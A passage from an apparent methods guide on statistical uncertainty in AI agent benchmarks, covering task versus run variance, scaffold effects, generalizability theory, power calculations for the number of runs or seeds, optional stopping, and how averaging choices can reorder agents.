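*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of uncertainty for recent coding agents. Professional engineers wrote the benchmark's 100 tasks as change requests for real code repositories, and each run can earn partial credit. Seven models attempted every task five times in the same scaffold, though each used the kind of tools its provider had designed it for. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, while the lowest three models scored between 32% and 34%.

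The 95% intervals extended 0.4 to 1.9 points to either side of the scores for rerunning the same tasks, and 3.3 to 5.5 points for a new set of similar tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that rerunning the agents barely changes the scores and that most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the benchmark.

The repeated runs were still more useful for some models than for others. Claude Fable 5.1's scores had an average standard deviation of 16.9 points across runs of the same task, compared with 7.3 for Astra. A rough calculation from the published figures gives an ICC of about 0.5 for Fable and 0.9 for Astra. With one run per task instead of five, Fable's interval for new tasks would have widened from ±3.7 points to about ±4.7, and Astra's from ±5.5 to about ±5.6.

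Fable was the least consistent model within tasks but had the narrowest run-to-run interval, ±0.4 points, probably by luck. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated the interval from five overall scores, one for each round of runs, and Fable's five happened to lie close together. Wang warns that this method can be quite inaccurate and recommends using the results on individual questions. Vrdoljak and colleagues attribute the narrow interval to Fable's variability averaging out across tasks, but averaging over 100 tasks narrows every model's interval by the same factor. Fable's within-task standard deviation of 16.9 points should still leave an interval of about ±1.5 or more. The main finding doesn't change, since ±1.5 is well below ±3.7.

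The 100 tasks come from only 17 engineers, so if tasks by the same person resemble one another, the intervals are too narrow for tasks by other people. Vrdoljak and colleagues also excluded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the scores describe only runs that finish within the limits. An agent that sometimes runs out of steps in use will probably do worse than its score here.

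Task choice matters less for the difference between two similar systems that attempt the same tasks. If both tend to fail the same tasks, the difficulty of those tasks cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise in these differences typically exceeds the noise from task choice. For one pair of models in training that had started from the same saved version, the standard error from task choice was about a sixth of the standard error from run-to-run noise, so repeated runs were worthwhile.

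Opus 5.5 and Astra are less alike. Their scores on individual tasks have a correlation of only 0.42 and differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks. Opus leads by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 9.7. Variation between runs would account for only about ±1.4 points of that interval.

### When the claim is about the underlying model

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its language model, though people often read it as a fact about the model. In the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in one scaffold and by half a point in the other. Ten passes through 500 tasks measured both gaps precisely, but they can't show how large the gap would be in a third scaffold.

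The ranking can also reverse. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested models on web navigation in two scaffolds and found that Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. Small tests make such effects hard to separate from luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on the same 15 customer-service tasks, running each task once. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 0.400 to 0.667 depending on the scaffold. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold with nothing changed moved its rate from 0.733 to 0.867, so luck could explain a good part of GPT-4o's range. One scaffold, however, came last for all three models, which would happen about one time in 16 if the scaffolds were equally good.

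Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They used *generalizability theory*, a method from psychological measurement for working out how far a result extends beyond the conditions that produced it.

The analyst first chooses the object of measurement, the thing whose ranking should hold up, which here is either the model or the complete system of model and scaffold. The analyst then lists the conditions that could have been different, such as the tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks, and estimates how much each contributes to the variation in results. Hardy and colleagues did this with a statistical model of the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which adds up separate effects for the task, the model, the scaffold and each pair of these. The effect of a pair is called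 an interaction. For example, a model and a scaffold interact when the model does better in that scaffold than expected from its general ability and the scaffold's general quality.

Next, the analyst decides which effects count as signal and which as noise for the chosen claim. When all the models use the same scaffold, any benefit it gives them equally can't change their ranking and can be ignored. An interaction between model and scaffold can change the ranking, so it counts as noise when the claim is about models. When the claim ranks complete systems, the same interaction is part of the signal, because the buyer will get that model in that scaffold.

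Finally, averaging over more conditions shrinks the noise. With M tasks and K scaffolds, and V for the variance of each effect, the reliability of a ranking of models is

V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model × task)/M + V(model × scaffold)/K + V(remainder)/(MK)]

The reliability is 1 if the measured differences would persist under all similar conditions and 0 if none would. As the number of tasks M grows, the terms divided by M shrink to zero, but V(model × scaffold)/K remains and limits how high the reliability can be.

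Hardy and colleagues analyzed 22 benchmarks. Nine come from the leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues built, with 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds. (A model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two.) The other 13 come from a second collection, the Harbor Index, and enter only the analysis that pools benchmarks. For the nine, the estimated reliabilities were:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
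|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
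| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All nine benchmarks rank complete systems reliably, with reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, but their reliability for ranking the underlying models ranges from 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise model reliability by at most 0.10, the gain on τ-bench Airline. Online Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and its model reliability is low because the ranking of models changes with the scaffold.

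A benchmark can have a reliability of 0.99 and still fail to separate the top two systems. Reliability depends on how much the systems differ, and a list that runs from very weak to very strong is easy to put in rough order. A reliable ranking can also come with unreliable scores. An easy set of tasks or a generally helpful scaffold affects all models alike, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it can change whether a model exceeds a fixed threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that reliability was lower for scores than for rankings on all nine benchmarks, and near zero on several.

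### What pooling benchmarks adds

A claim about general ability across many kinds of agent work has to hold for new benchmarks too, so a model's particular strength on one benchmark counts as noise. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking of models by general ability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

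Hardy and colleagues' variance estimates show where the gain comes from. Persistent differences between models have a variance of about 0.61 on the log-odds scale. Interactions contribute 0.27 for model and benchmark, 0.13 for model and scaffold, and 0.30 for all three together. These total 0.70, more than the variance between models, and adding tasks within one benchmark reduces none of them. The table applies the formula to an evaluator limited to 100 runs per model. The results differ slightly from Hardy and colleagues' projections, which also account for uncertainty in the variances.

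| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 benchmark, 1 scaffold, 100 tasks | 0.45 |
| 1 benchmark, 1 scaffold, 50 tasks run twice | 0.45 at best |
| 1 benchmark, 2 scaffolds, 50 tasks in each | 0.53 |
| 9 benchmarks, 1 scaffold, 100 tasks in total | 0.72 |
| 9 benchmarks, 2 scaffolds, 50 tasks in total in each | 0.79 |

With one benchmark and one scaffold, unlimited tasks would only reach 0.46.

Pooling can also save money. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. When they drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random 500 times, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all the tasks, though the top model was the same in only 83% of the draws. Someone who needs an agent only for coding gains much less from pooling, because they want to measure a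 model's particular strength at coding.

### How firm the scaffold results are

The main weakness of the analysis is that each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. A variance estimated from two scaffolds is very uncertain. Hardy and colleagues also calculated how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. On Online Mind2Web the agreement was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.58. On USACO it was 0.38, but that figure must depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. USACO has 13 models and 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds.

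Kapoor and colleagues excluded one of the τ-bench Airline scaffolds after discovering that the examples in its prompt included actual benchmark tasks. Hardy and colleagues list that scaffold among the three they analyzed. If some models benefited more than others from the leaked examples, the leak would distort the estimated interaction on τ-bench Airline, the benchmark where extra tasks gave the largest gain.

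The data also include few cases where the same model ran more than once on the same task in the same scaffold. Random variation between runs is therefore mixed with any effect specific to a particular combination of model, scaffold and task. Hardy and colleagues count both as noise, which is reasonable for a claim about models, but it means their study can't show how much an evaluator would gain from repeating runs.

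*Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates the abilities of 38 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, once from runs in a single scaffold and once from all 112 combinations of model and scaffold. The two sets of estimates correlate at 0.974. This suggests that the broad order of models can survive a change of scaffold, but the test is generous because the larger data set includes the single-scaffold runs and has only about three scaffolds per model.

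For safety scores, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gives a reliability of 0.25 (95% interval 0 to 0.88) for ranking five models across four scaffolds and four benchmarks. The interval is so wide that five models were too few to tell a useless ranking from a good one. Most of the noise came from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others. The safest conclusion from all these studies is that one scaffold isn't enough to support a claim about a model. How much reliability a second or third scaffold would add is much less certain.

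### When the claim is about a training method

The standard error for a claim about a training method must also include the variance between trainings. If each training shifts the success rate on all tasks by a random amount, the formula for the standard error gains a term equal to the variance of that shift divided by the number of trainings. Suppose the standard deviation of the shift is 4 points in the worked example. One trained model with five runs on each of the 100 tasks gives a standard error of 5.7 points for the method on new tasks. Five trained models, each with one run per task, give 4.5 points with the same total number of evaluation runs.

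The shift can be much larger than that. For Sahu and Pandey's job-search correction, the standard error of the mean over five training runs is about 17 percentage points, and testing those five models further would barely reduce it. In their later experiment, the choice of training data mattered even more than the seed, so a claim that should hold for new training data needs several data sets as well as several seeds.

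### Spending the next part of the budget

An evaluator can compare the options by estimating how much each would reduce the variance for the intended claim and dividing that reduction by the option's price. In the worked example, with 100 tasks and one run each, suppose there is money for another 100 runs. If the claim is about these tasks, running each one again reduces the standard error from 3.2 to 2.2 points, and adding other tasks doesn't help. If the claim is about new tasks, running each task again reduces the standard error from 5.0 to 4.5 points, while adding 100 tasks reduces it to 3.5.

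This assumes that more tasks are available for free. If writing and checking a task costs as much as ten runs, the money for a second run of the existing tasks would buy only nine new ones and lower the standard error to 4.8, so the second run is the better choice. Mustahsan and colleagues also advise using all the available tasks before adding runs. The benefit of reruns fades quickly. After five runs per task in the example, randomness between runs adds 0.02 to the variance per task, while the choice of tasks adds 0.15.

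To support a claim about the underlying model, an evaluator should usually add a second scaffold next, and for a claim about general ability, another benchmark. For a claim about a training method, the evaluator should add another training seed. These additions take priority when the evaluator has only one scaffold, benchmark or training run, because the variance between them can't be estimated from a single one. If adding a second isn't feasible, the evaluator can still publish a sound result by limiting the claim to the trained model and scaffold tested.

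## Choosing the number of runs

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two groups of five training runs on Half-Cheetah. Both groups used the same standard implementation of DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, with different seeds. The first group's average score was still significantly higher (p = 0.031) by Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads. A 95% bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points, which also excludes zero. The result was a *false positive*, like the one Islam and colleagues got by splitting ten runs of TRPO.

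The significance level, usually 5%, is how often a test should produce a false positive when two systems are equally good. With few runs, the actual rate can be higher. Colas and colleagues took 42 training runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and tested each pair of groups for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time and Welch's test somewhat more than 5%.

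A *false negative* is the opposite error, in which the test misses a real difference. *Power* is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. In a second example, Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG that really were different. Five runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905 points, but the difference was not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1). They calculated that if the true gap was as large as the observed one, the test would miss it 51% of the time with five runs per variant and 19% of the time with ten. When they used ten runs of each, the difference was significant.

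The 51% and 19% figures assume a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction, but p = 0.1 is the two-sided value. A two-sided test with ten runs would miss the gap about 31% of the time and would need 13 runs to reach 80% power.

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 comparisons, 20 of which involve a real difference. At the 5% level, it should expect four false positives from the other 80. With 80% power, it should also detect 16 of the real differences, so 20% of its significant results would be false. With 50% power, it should detect ten, and that share would rise to 29%.

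### The formula

If two agents each get n independent runs, and single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ for both, each agent's mean score has a variance of σ²/n. The difference between the means has twice that variance, so its standard error is σ√(2/n).

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is Δ, observed gaps scatter around Δ in a bell curve. About 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center, so 80% power requires Δ to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

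Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n, and writing z for the two multipliers, gives

n = 2 (z for significance + z for power)² σ²/Δ²

At the usual settings this is about 16 × (σ/Δ)² runs per agent. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues applied the formula to the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their coding experiment. The table gives the number of runs needed per agent for 80% power at significance levels of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001.

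| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 / 12 / 17 | 36 / 53 / 77 | 51 / 76 / 111 |
| 2 points | 2 / 3 / 5 | 9 / 14 / 20 | 13 / 19 / 28 |
| 5 points | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 5 |
| 10 points | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 2 |

At the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Raising the power to 95% for the 2-point gain takes 15 runs per agent. Each run is one pass through all 500 tasks and used more than 200 million tokens, so comparing two agents with enough runs to detect a 1-point gain would use about 15 billion tokens.

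### What the formula assumes

The σ in this table measures only variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so the numbers apply to claims about SWE-Bench-Verified, not to new tasks. The formula also treats the two sets of runs as independent. A paired design, which compares the agents' results task by task, can need fewer runs when the claim extends to new tasks.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator already knows σ. An evaluator who estimates σ from the same runs has to use a t-test, which requires a larger gap when n is small. This makes little difference for a 2-point gain with σ at 1.5, where nine runs give about 76% power and ten are enough for 80%. For a 5-point gain, the formula gives two runs, but a t-test would detect the gain only 45% of the time with two runs per agent, compared with 86% with three. The entries of 1 in the table are usable only with a σ from earlier work,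 because σ can't be estimated from a single run per agent.

A bell curve is a safer assumption for benchmark totals than for training results. A total over 500 tasks adds up many small, nearly independent random outcomes, and such sums tend toward a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues tested whether the scores of each of their twelve configurations fit a bell curve, and only one departed from it significantly. With twelve tests at the 5% level, at least one would show a significant departure by chance almost half the time. However, with ten runs per configuration, the tests would detect only large departures.

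### How often the worse agent comes out ahead

Someone who only wants to pick the better of two agents can accept weaker evidence than a significant result. Suppose the true gap is 2 points and σ is 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.12 points, so the better agent's expected lead is 0.94 standard deviations, and the worse agent scores higher about 17% of the time. With five runs each, the standard error of the difference in means falls to 0.95 points, and the worse agent has the higher mean about 2% of the time.

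| Runs per agent | Wrong order, 2-point gap | Wrong order, 1-point gap | Significant result, 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 32% | 16% |
| 3 | 5% | 21% | 37% |
| 5 | 2% | 15% | 56% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 8% | 81% |

The last column treats σ as known. Five runs put the agents in the right order about 98% of the time but give a significant result only a little more than half the time. A team choosing between two agents that cost the same can reasonably pick the one with the higher average after five runs, but a researcher who publishes the difference as a finding needs more runs.

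Significant results from too few runs also exaggerate the difference. With one run each and σ at 1.5, the measured gap must exceed 4.2 points to be significant, which is more than twice a true gap of 2 points. With five runs each, the significant measured gaps would average about 2.7 points for the same true gap.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, compared two configurations of an agent on five coding tasks. In a single run, one beat the other by 0.054, largely because of a 0.300 advantage on one task. When she repeated the test three times per configuration, the average lead fell to 0.0035 (95% interval −0.0005 to 0.0074), and both configurations scored 0.800 every time on the task with the 0.300 advantage.

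### The smallest difference worth detecting

Jarmak advises setting Δ to the smallest difference that would change the decision, and writing it down before any results arrive. Suppose a company would pay for a more expensive agent only if it solved at least three more tasks in every hundred. With Δ at 3 points and σ at 1.5, the formula gives four runs per agent, and a t-test needs six. A 1-point gain wouldn't change the purchase, so the company has no reason to pay for the 36 runs per agent needed to detect it.

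The gap observed in a pilot is a poor choice for Δ, though Colas and colleagues used their pilot's gap, 1,382 points, in their second example. A gap measured from five runs per variant is very uncertain, and researchers are more likely to follow up a pilot when its gap is large. The gap therefore tends to overstate the true difference, and the follow-up tends to have too few runs to detect that difference.

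When the budget fixes the number of runs, the evaluator can rearrange the formula to calculate the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that the experiment can detect at the chosen power. At 80% power, it is about 4σ/√n. With σ at 1.5, it is 5.9 points for one run per agent, 3.4 for three, 2.7 for five and 1.9 for ten. Publishing it helps readers interpret a result that isn't significant. Five runs per agent can show that a 5-point difference is unlikely, but they provide little evidence about a 1-point difference.

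### Estimating the standard deviation

The required number of runs depends on the square of σ, so an error in σ can change it substantially. In an example from Colas and colleagues, the right number is 17 runs per algorithm. If a pilot of five runs per algorithm underestimates both standard deviations by 40%, the calculation gives seven runs, which would detect the difference a little less than half the time. A set of five runs underestimates the standard deviation by that much about one time in six, and both sets do so only about 3% of the time. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives.

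Even 20 runs leave a wide range. The table shows what a pilot's measured standard deviation of 1.5 points implies for detecting a 2-point gain, assuming scores are normally distributed.

| Pilot runs | 95% interval for σ | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 to 4.3 points | 4 to 73 |
| 10 | 1.0 to 2.7 points | 5 to 30 |
| 20 | 1.1 to 2.2 points | 6 to 19 |

A pilot of 20 full passes would also be larger than the nine-pass evaluation it was meant to plan. For a benchmark with many pass-or-fail tasks, two passes can be enough, because the results on individual tasks give more information about σ than the two totals do. Two runs of a task with success rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of tasks that disagree estimates the average of p(1 − p). Dividing this by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives σ. If an agent's two passes through 500 tasks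 disagree on 110 of them, the estimate of σ is √(0.11/500), or about 1.5 points, with a 95% margin of about 0.1 points either way. This works only if random variation on one task is independent of variation on the others. A slow server that affects a whole pass would make the true σ larger than the estimate, so it's worth checking the estimate against the totals from a few full passes.

There is no such shortcut for training seeds, because one unlucky training run can lower the score on every task at once. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training language models with reinforcement learning, warns that the formula for seeds should use only the spread between independently trained models, not the variation between checkpoints of a single training run. In Verma's experiments, the standard deviation between seeds was about 5 percentage points. With that spread,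 detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. In the coding example, detecting a 2-point gain took only nine evaluation runs because σ was less than a third as large.

Reducing σ can help more than adding runs. Verma found that training with a compressed 4-bit number format gave about a third of the standard deviation of 16-bit training, which cut the required seeds from 56 to about seven. But the results from those seven seeds apply to 4-bit training, and a method that helps there may not help at 16 bits. Jarmak similarly objects to testing an agent at a lower temperature than users will run it at, because the test would then measure a different system.

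### Why the number has to be fixed in advance

Adding runs after an inconclusive result raises the risk of a false positive if the evaluator would have stopped at a significant one. For example, an evaluator might compare two agents after five runs each, find p = 0.1 and add five more runs, but would have announced a difference at p = 0.04. Equal agents then have two chances to produce a false positive. Because the second test reuses the first five runs, the risk rises from 5% to about 8% rather than doubling.

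Each time an evaluator adds runs and tests all the data again, the chance of a false positive rises. With equal batches of runs and a test at the 5% level after each batch, the chance is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after 20. With no limit on the number of runs, a significant result is certain to appear eventually, even if there is no real difference. The p-value moves up and down as runs come in, and an evaluator who stops at the first significant result never collects the runs that might have reversed it.

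In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) list a more extreme version as a common error, in which a researcher keeps re-running an experiment, sometimes in new environments, until the favored algorithm wins. They also warn against replacing a bad run with one from a new seed. Both practices selectively keep lucky results.

The simplest protection is to choose the number of runs before comparing the agents. A pilot can still inform that choice if the evaluator looks only at the spread of the scores, not at which agent is ahead. Evaluators who need to look at results as they arrive can use sequential tests, which set stricter thresholds to account for early stopping.

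Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a published result for SAC, a widely used algorithm for robot control, on Half-Cheetah, using 30 seeds instead of the original five. Their average was lower than the published one, and their runs varied more. Part of the difference came from 10,000 random actions at the start of training, which were in the original code but not mentioned in the original paper. Adding them brought the average close to the published value. The range between the best and worst runs was still wider, as one would expect with six times as many seeds. When Patterson and colleagues deliberately kept only the best five of their 30 seeds, both the average and the range came much closer to the original. This doesn't prove that the original researchers selected seeds, since five ordinary runs would also have a narrower range than 30, but it does show that a reader can't tell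 from a published curve whether seeds were selected.

### Why published advice ranges from 5 to 100

Much of the disagreement disappears when the difference is measured in standard deviations, as the *relative effect size* Δ/σ. The formula needs nothing else from the data. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives about 100 seeds for a relative effect of 0.5, about 20 for an effect of 1, and 5 to 10 for an effect of 2, all at 80% power. For the same effects, the formula gives 63, 16 and 4. The 100 is probably a generous rounding, because the paper elsewhere gives "more than 50" for an effect of 0.5.

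The guide also tested a real case, with 192 training runs each of SAC and a rival algorithm, TD3, on Half-Cheetah. SAC's average was higher by 0.93 standard deviations, which the guide calls a relatively strong effect. Detecting this difference took 10 to 15 seeds per algorithm with tests that compare means and 15 to 20 with tests that compare medians, so a researcher with five seeds would probably have missed it. The range for means is a little below the 19 seeds that the formula gives for bell curves.

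Some advice is about estimating one system's average rather than comparing two systems. Patterson and colleagues write that five runs are too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed. In their example, about 5% of agents trained with DQN, a form of deep Q-learning, do extremely badly on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld. Ten runs have about a 60% chance of including none of these failures. When that happens, DQN looks better and more consistent than it is. Patterson and colleagues found about 20 runs enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this case and 30 enough for an accurate average. That seems optimistic, since 30 runs would still include no failures 21% of the time. An evaluator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

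A third kind of advice bases the number of runs on the width of the interval. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026), which tests whether learning agents respect safety limits, includes an experiment with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With three seeds, the intervals of the competing methods overlapped for most of training, so their order was unclear. Averaged over tasks, the interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The paper concludes that seeds beyond five add little on most tasks, but its main results use ten, with intervals of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

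This is compatible with Verma's 99 seeds. An interval of 22% is narrow enough to show that one method scores twice as high as another, but too wide to show a difference of 2%. Jordan and colleagues' figure of 100 seeds is for a different question, namely when confidence intervals become reliable.

A fixed number of runs, such as five or 30, is based on typical values of σ and Δ and a typical shape of the results. An evaluator whose case differs on any of these should redo the calculation. Patterson and colleagues accept three runs when both the agent and the environment are deterministic.

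### What researchers used in 2025 and 2026

Five seeds per method is a common choice, and it gives a t-test 80% power to detect a difference of about 2.0 standard deviations. At the same power, the smallest detectable difference is about 3.1 standard deviations with three seeds, 1.3 with ten and 0.9 with 20.

Studies that retrain a system tend to have the fewest repetitions. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) uses three seeds per method to test a faster way to train language models, and describes the gains as showing "strong robustness". Three seeds can support that claim if the gain is much larger than the spread between seeds, but not if the two are similar in size. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of how much training data robot arms need, trains two to four models per condition. One method did worse with 100 demonstrations than the trend suggested, and the researchers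 say they can't tell from two seeds whether this dip is just ordinary variation.

*Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) is similarly careful with five seeds. The researchers trained a program to choose drug doses in simulated clinical trials and compared two learning rates. At one rate, the program identified the correct dose in 53.8% to 58.1% of trials, depending on the seed, and the paper doesn't claim that either rate is better. A range of 4.3 points over five seeds suggests a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of at least 3 or 4 points.

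Researchers use more seeds when each run takes little compute. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 8 to 24 seeds for its small simulations.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe a single run as the norm for language-model agents, so papers that repeat their runs are more careful than most. But what changes between seeds differs from paper to paper. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), which tests agents in Minecraft, runs all five agent seeds in the same generated world, so its results describe variation in the agent in that world only. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) also uses five seeds in most experiments, but each seed draws new tasks and a new arrangement of facts among the agents, so the spread in its results includes variation from the tasks as well as from the agents.

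The number of seeds can also be much smaller than the number of observations. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) lists five seeds, but each seed starts 200 separate trials with their own random draws, and the researchers pool all 1,000 trials into one interval. Pooling is legitimate because nothing carries over between trials. If each seed had trained a new model, the trials under that seed would all depend on the same model. *SciLENS* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of five runs of a research agent but tests significance on the scores of individual tasks, so the power of its tests depends mainly on the number of tasks.

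*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) shows how to choose the number of seeds when comparing many systems. The researchers had language models play games against one another and set the significance level at 5% and the power at 80%. For each game and each possible number of seeds, they calculated the minimum detectable effect and then the share of model pairs whose scores differed by at least that much. A game in which most models score about the same needs more seeds than one in which their scores differ widely, and for some close pairs no practical number of seeds will be enough.

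## Combining runs and tasks into one score

An agent evaluation produces a grid of scores, with one row for each task and one column for each run. Most benchmarks reduce that grid to a single number. The evaluator can average the runs of each task and then combine the tasks, or pool all the runs and combine them in one step. Either method can use a mean, a median or an average that leaves out extreme scores. These choices can change which agent scores highest.

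Suppose two agents attempt four tasks, with four runs on each. Agent A scores 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0 on every task, while agent B always scores 0.5. The *interquartile mean* (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of a set of scores and averages the rest. Of A's 16 scores, it drops four of the 0.2s and all four 2.0s. The remaining eight scores are all 0.2, so A's IQM is 0.2 and B wins with 0.5. But if the evaluator first averages the four runs on each task, A has four task means of 0.65, so its IQM is 0.65 and A wins.

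Both calculations are correct, but they estimate different things. The IQM over all runs describes a typical run, and A's typical run is worse than B's. The IQM over task means describes A's average on a typical task, which includes its rare high scores. B is probably the better choice for someone who will train the agent once and use the result, while A is better for someone whose benefit adds up over many runs, as profits do.

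In *SUN* (2026), which introduces an exploration method for reinforcement learning, the IQM dropped bad runs instead of good ones. One version of the method came second by IQM but fifth by median, because it collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. The IQM discards those runs, but they still lower the averages used to calculate the median. A different version came first under every measure.

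### When the order makes no difference

With plain means and the same number of runs on every task, the order of averaging doesn't matter. The mean of all runs, the mean of the task means and the mean of the scores from each pass all divide the same sum by the same count. So the pass@1 that Bjarnason and colleagues report equals the average of their ten single-pass scores.

Unequal run counts can reverse a ranking even with plain means. This can happen when agents C and D each make 50 attempts but divide them differently between an easy task and a hard one.

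| Agent | Easy task | Hard task | Mean of the two tasks | All runs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 of 10 (90%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 60% | 42% |
| D | 32 of 40 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 50% | 68% |

C is better on both tasks, but D has the higher pooled rate because most of its runs were on the easy task. Run counts can become unequal when an evaluator discards runs after server failures or repeats tasks that gave unclear results. Averaging within each task first, then across tasks, prevents the reversal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) does this for Atari games that come in several modified versions, so that games with more versions don't count for more.

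The weights on task averages should reflect the agent's intended use, not how many usable runs each task has. Equal weights therefore aren't always right. A company that gets nine easy jobs for every hard one should weight the easy-task average nine times as heavily as the hard-task average.

A score that multiplies several components also depends on whether they are multiplied before or after averaging across tasks. Suppose an agent scores 1 and 0 on the two components of one task, and 0 and 1 on those of another. The product is 0 on both tasks, so the average product is 0. But each component averages 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organize scattered information, therefore calculates its main score for each task before averaging.

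### Six ways to summarize the same runs

Agarwal and colleagues describe six summaries for a benchmark whose tasks share a common scale. Five are single numbers, and the table shows these five for agents A and B.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average all the runs | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Median of task means | Average the runs of each task, then take the middle task | 0.65 | 0.50 |
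| IQM | Pool all the runs, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | Average the shortfall from a target, here 1, counting runs above the target as zero | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Probability of improvement | On each task, find the share of run pairs in which this agent beats the other (ties count half), then average over tasks | 0.25 | 0.75 |

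A leads on two of the five and B on three. A wins a quarter of the pairs by 1.5 points and loses the rest by 0.3, but the probability of improvement doesn't account for the size of each win.

The sixth summary, a *performance profile*, is a curve that shows the share of runs above each possible score. A's curve falls from 100% to 25% at a score of 0.2 and stays there until 2.0. B's stays at 100% until 0.5 and then drops to zero. If no score is negative, the area under the curve equals the mean, and the IQM and optimality gap are also areas on the same graph. An agent whose curve is never below the other's does at least as well on all three measures. A's and B's curves cross at 0.5, so which agent ranks higher depends on how much weight a measure gives to A's advantage at high scores and B's at low ones. Agarwal and colleagues write that curves often cross on benchmarks with many tasks.

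The IQM needs care when a single task has very few runs. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and a quarter of three runs is 0.75 of a run. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) therefore gives the lowest and highest of three scores a weight of 0.25 each and the middle score a weight of 1, then divides by 1.5. For scores of 0, 0.9 and 1.0, this gives 0.77. Software that drops only whole runs would drop none and return the plain mean, 0.63.

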